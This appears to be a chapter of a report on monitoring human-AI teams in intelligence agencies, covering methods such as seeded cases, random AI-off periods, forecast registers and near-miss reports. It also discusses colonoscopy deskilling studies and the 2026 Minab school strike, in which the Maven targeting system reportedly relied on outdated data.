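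The team's performance can also change after the trial. In the earlier example, a team whose analysts corrected 60% of the AI's errors scored 88%. If a heavier workload left them time to correct only 30%, the team's score would fall to 82%, even though the AI had not changed. The provider may also update the model, or an adversary may learn which inputs cause it to make errors.

In medicine, AI tools for colonoscopy did better in trials than in one hospital's routine work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. When Zhou's hospital tried such a tool for three months, the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and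 the hospital did not keep the tool. This result may not apply elsewhere, but the hospital would not have learned it from the published trials.

Ish and colleagues recommend making evaluation part of an AI system's regular maintenance. The agency should keep collecting test data and retune the system as analysts' review time changes. It should also check whether people still use the system as planned, because a new use may require a different measure of success.

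### Six ways to monitor a team

| Method | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged introduction | Whether the tool helps in its first months | Some offices wait for a useful tool |
| Random cases or periods without the AI | Whether the tool still helps | Worse judgements on those cases, if it does |
| Seeded cases | Whether analysts catch known errors | Analysts' time, and the risk that false material escapes |
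| Blind re-analysis of a random sample | Errors that nobody reported | A second analyst's time |
| Register of forecasts | Changes in accuracy and calibration | A long wait for outcomes |
| Near-miss reports | How severe errors arise, and who stops them | Time to investigate, and protection for those who report |

A *staged introduction* works for a new tool just as it does for a new model version, but the agency can compare offices with and without the tool only until the last office gets it. The agency could withhold the tool from some offices for a year, but if the tool adds five right answers per hundred judgements, those offices will make about 50 avoidable errors in every 1,000 judgements.

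*Switching the AI off at random* for some cases lets the agency keep comparing judgements made with and without it after everyone has the tool. The agency should decide whether the AI is off for each case when the case arrives, because analysts who know that it will be off on Tuesday may save their hardest questions for Wednesday. Suppose the agency withholds the AI from 5% of its 20,000 judgements a year and eventually learns the right answer in half of all cases. It can then compare 500 judgements made without the AI with 9,500 made with it. That gives it nearly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% accuracy, if the judgements are roughly independent. The agency can exempt urgent warnings, but then the comparison won't show how the AI affects them.

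*Seeded cases* are cases with known answers that the agency slips into the normal workload. Some could contain an error, such as an AI summary that reverses the meaning of a cable. If analysts catch 80% of these errors one year and 60% the next, they have probably become less careful. However, the agency needs about 80 independent cases in each year to reliably detect a drop that large. As in a trial, the errors have to be rare, and staff should agree to the practice in advance. A supervisor must also be able to withdraw every false item before it reaches a real report.

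In *blind re-analysis*, a second analyst works through the same file without seeing the AI's output or the first analyst's conclusion. The agency has to pick the files at random, because files that drew complaints will contain more errors than usual. Suppose it re-analyses 200 of the year's 20,000 judgements and confirms six severe errors. The best estimate is then 600 severe errors a year, with a plausible range of about 200 to 1,300.

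When an AI-assisted analyst and an unaided one disagree, either could be right, so someone else has to settle it, preferably with evidence that arrived later. Analysts also disagree without AI. If two unaided analysts disagree on 15% of files, and an unaided analyst disagrees with an AI-assisted one on 25%, only the extra ten points might be due to the tool.

A *register of forecasts* stores the AI's probability, the analyst's final probability and the deadline, so the agency can score both forecasts once the outcome is known. Suppose the team's Brier score worsens from 0.14 to 0.18 in a year. If the AI's score worsens by the same amount, the questions may have become harder, but if it stays at 0.14, the more likely cause is how analysts use its advice. To measure augmentation, the agency also needs some forecasts from analysts who have not seen the AI's.

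*Near-miss reports* preserve details that people soon forget. For an incident like the chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship, a useful record would include the question, the model version, the AI's exact answer and the sources it displayed. It would also name everyone who approved the report, list the sources each of them opened, and explain how somebody noticed the mistake. A rise in such reports may be good news, because staff may have become more willing to report errors.

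The agency can estimate how many errors it is missing by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose reviewers find 20 severe errors, readers find 30, and 10 errors appear on both lists. Readers found half of the errors that reviewers found, so if the two groups search independently, readers probably found about half of all errors. That puts the total at about 60. The two groups found 40 between them, so about 20 remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

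Testing every month raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many outcomes does in a trial. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The agency can use a stricter threshold for routine monthly figures, but should investigate every severe error immediately.

### Whether analysts lose their skills

Comparing analysts with and without the AI can mislead if the AI has made them worse at working alone. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that this can happen. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in late 2021, as part of a randomised trial. After that, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

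The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. The researchers compared the three months before the centres introduced the AI with the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures with the AI to allow time for the doctors to get used to it.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
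| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Comparing only the last two rows suggests that the AI added 2.9 points, but the rate with the AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' original rate. Neither difference is statistically significant, but whether the AI appears to help or harm can depend on the choice of baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI before.

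The study's main weakness is that patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the AI was introduced, although chance decided when the AI was on in the later period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. A busier clinic with different patients might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had not been introduced. Zhou adds that the paper does not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which could affect the adenoma detection rate considerably. It is also unclear whether the trial had randomised all the patients in the later group without AI.

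Other measures did not clearly worsen. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and they found cancer in six patients before the introduction and eight after. The centres with the highest original rates had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been partly due to luck.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, offer a less alarming interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They think this becomes unsafe only if the institution doesn't preserve the skills people need when the tool fails. They recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

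In a reply printed beside the letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials. An editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, draws the opposite conclusion from that study's results and is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The Polish result therefore justifies checking for a loss of skill, but not assuming one will occur.

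In intelligence, the worry so far rests on arguments, not measurements. A 2026 essay in the CIA's journal suggested that AI could reduce the exchanges with mentors that teach junior analysts to think through a problem. The Polish study cannot test that idea because all its doctors were experienced. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital systems that reward speed can make deep understanding harder to sustain. He adds that these pressures rarely cause immediate errors, so an agency that waits for errors may notice the pressures late. His argument is about digital systems in general, not only AI.

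In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, RAND had already advised the US Air Force to plan against the loss of analysts' skills (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025). The plan could include collections of data for training analysts to recognise useful information. This too is advice, not a finding that analysts have lost any skill.

An agency can measure the effect better than the Polish study could if it introduces the tool in stages. It should test everyone without AI before the first office gets the tool and again a year later, when some offices are still waiting:

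**Loss of skill = fall in users' unaided score − fall in the waiting group's unaided score**

Suppose analysts who use the AI are tested twice without it, and their score falls from 75% to 70%. Analysts who never had the AI fall from 75% to 74%, perhaps because the second test was harder. The estimated loss from using the AI is then four points. The agency may accept that loss if the AI is always available and the human-AI team scores 85%. It should be more worried if an enemy could cut off its network in a war, or if it relies on those same analysts to catch the AI's mistakes.

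### The strike on a school in Minab

When a decision ends badly, investigators have to work out whether the software, the data or the people were responsible. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Public evidence points to the United States, which has not accepted responsibility. President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it.

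American databases listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures suggest that a wall separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

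Planners used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Its data included the outdated record, and it recommended the school as a target for the first day.

In an early account of the Iran school strike, the New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought human error was a more likely cause than a fault in new technology. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, and blamed the people who compile target lists. It argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

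A Bloomberg investigation in September reported a larger role for the software. As Torpey recounts it, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on Maven. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said the features had caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for misses or false alarms.

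*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Software can work as its designers intended while its users wrongly believe that it checks something it does not. A test of Maven alone might not have revealed the problem, because evaluators who took their reference answers from the same outdated database would have marked the recommendation as correct.

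No one can divide the blame into percentages, either. The school would probably have come off the list if the 2019 note had reached the database or if a reviewer had compared old and new satellite pictures, so each failure contributed to the whole result rather than to a separate share of it.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for confirmation. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch. If a list of 1,000 targets contains five outdated records, reviewers who catch 80% of them leave one on the list, while hurried reviewers who catch 40% leave three. If the software made the hurry possible, its introduction would have tripled the number of errors left on the list, even though the software made no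 new mistakes.

An agency could separate the effect of the software from that of time pressure by running an exercise with four groups of planners. Two groups would use the software and two would not, and one group in each pair would have ample time while the other had little. Every group would receive a target list containing some outdated records. If planners with the software miss more of these records than planners without it, even with ample time, over-reliance is a likely cause. If they do worse only under time pressure, the agency should first examine the pace of work.

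Outsiders can't do this analysis for Minab because the main evidence is secret. According to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the Pentagon's report in April, and Central Command has kept it since. In July, Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting of the strike. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

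The public therefore doesn't know what Maven displayed about the site, who checked the record, or whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of the satellite pictures. Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked with Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. Most of these questions could be answered with the kind of logs that a good near-miss report contains.

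A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The state has this legal duty whether the mistake began in a database or on a screen.

### What official rules require

Both governments have published testing rules, though the main ones date from 2024 and may have changed since. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security. For uses it classed as high-impact, the framework required agencies to test the AI in realistic conditions, monitor it afterwards and train its operators. The following month, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers testing throughout a system's life. It applies to defence, not to civilian agencies such as MI5 and MI6.

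A later government can amend or withdraw these texts, and some of the detailed rules are secret. An evaluator should confirm which version applies to the agency at the end of 2026 before treating either text as binding.

Realistic testing can include the analyst, but it doesn't have to compare the analyst alone, the AI alone and the two working together. An agency could run only the AI on realistic files and argue that it had met a requirement for realistic testing. An evaluator who wants all three compared should write that into the contract or the agency's own test plan.

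An agency could also use the regular reviews of finished reports under the American directive on analytic standards to compare work done with and without the AI. It could switch the AI off for a few randomly chosen reports among those due for review, hide from the graders which ones they were, and score any forecasts in both groups once the outcomes are known.
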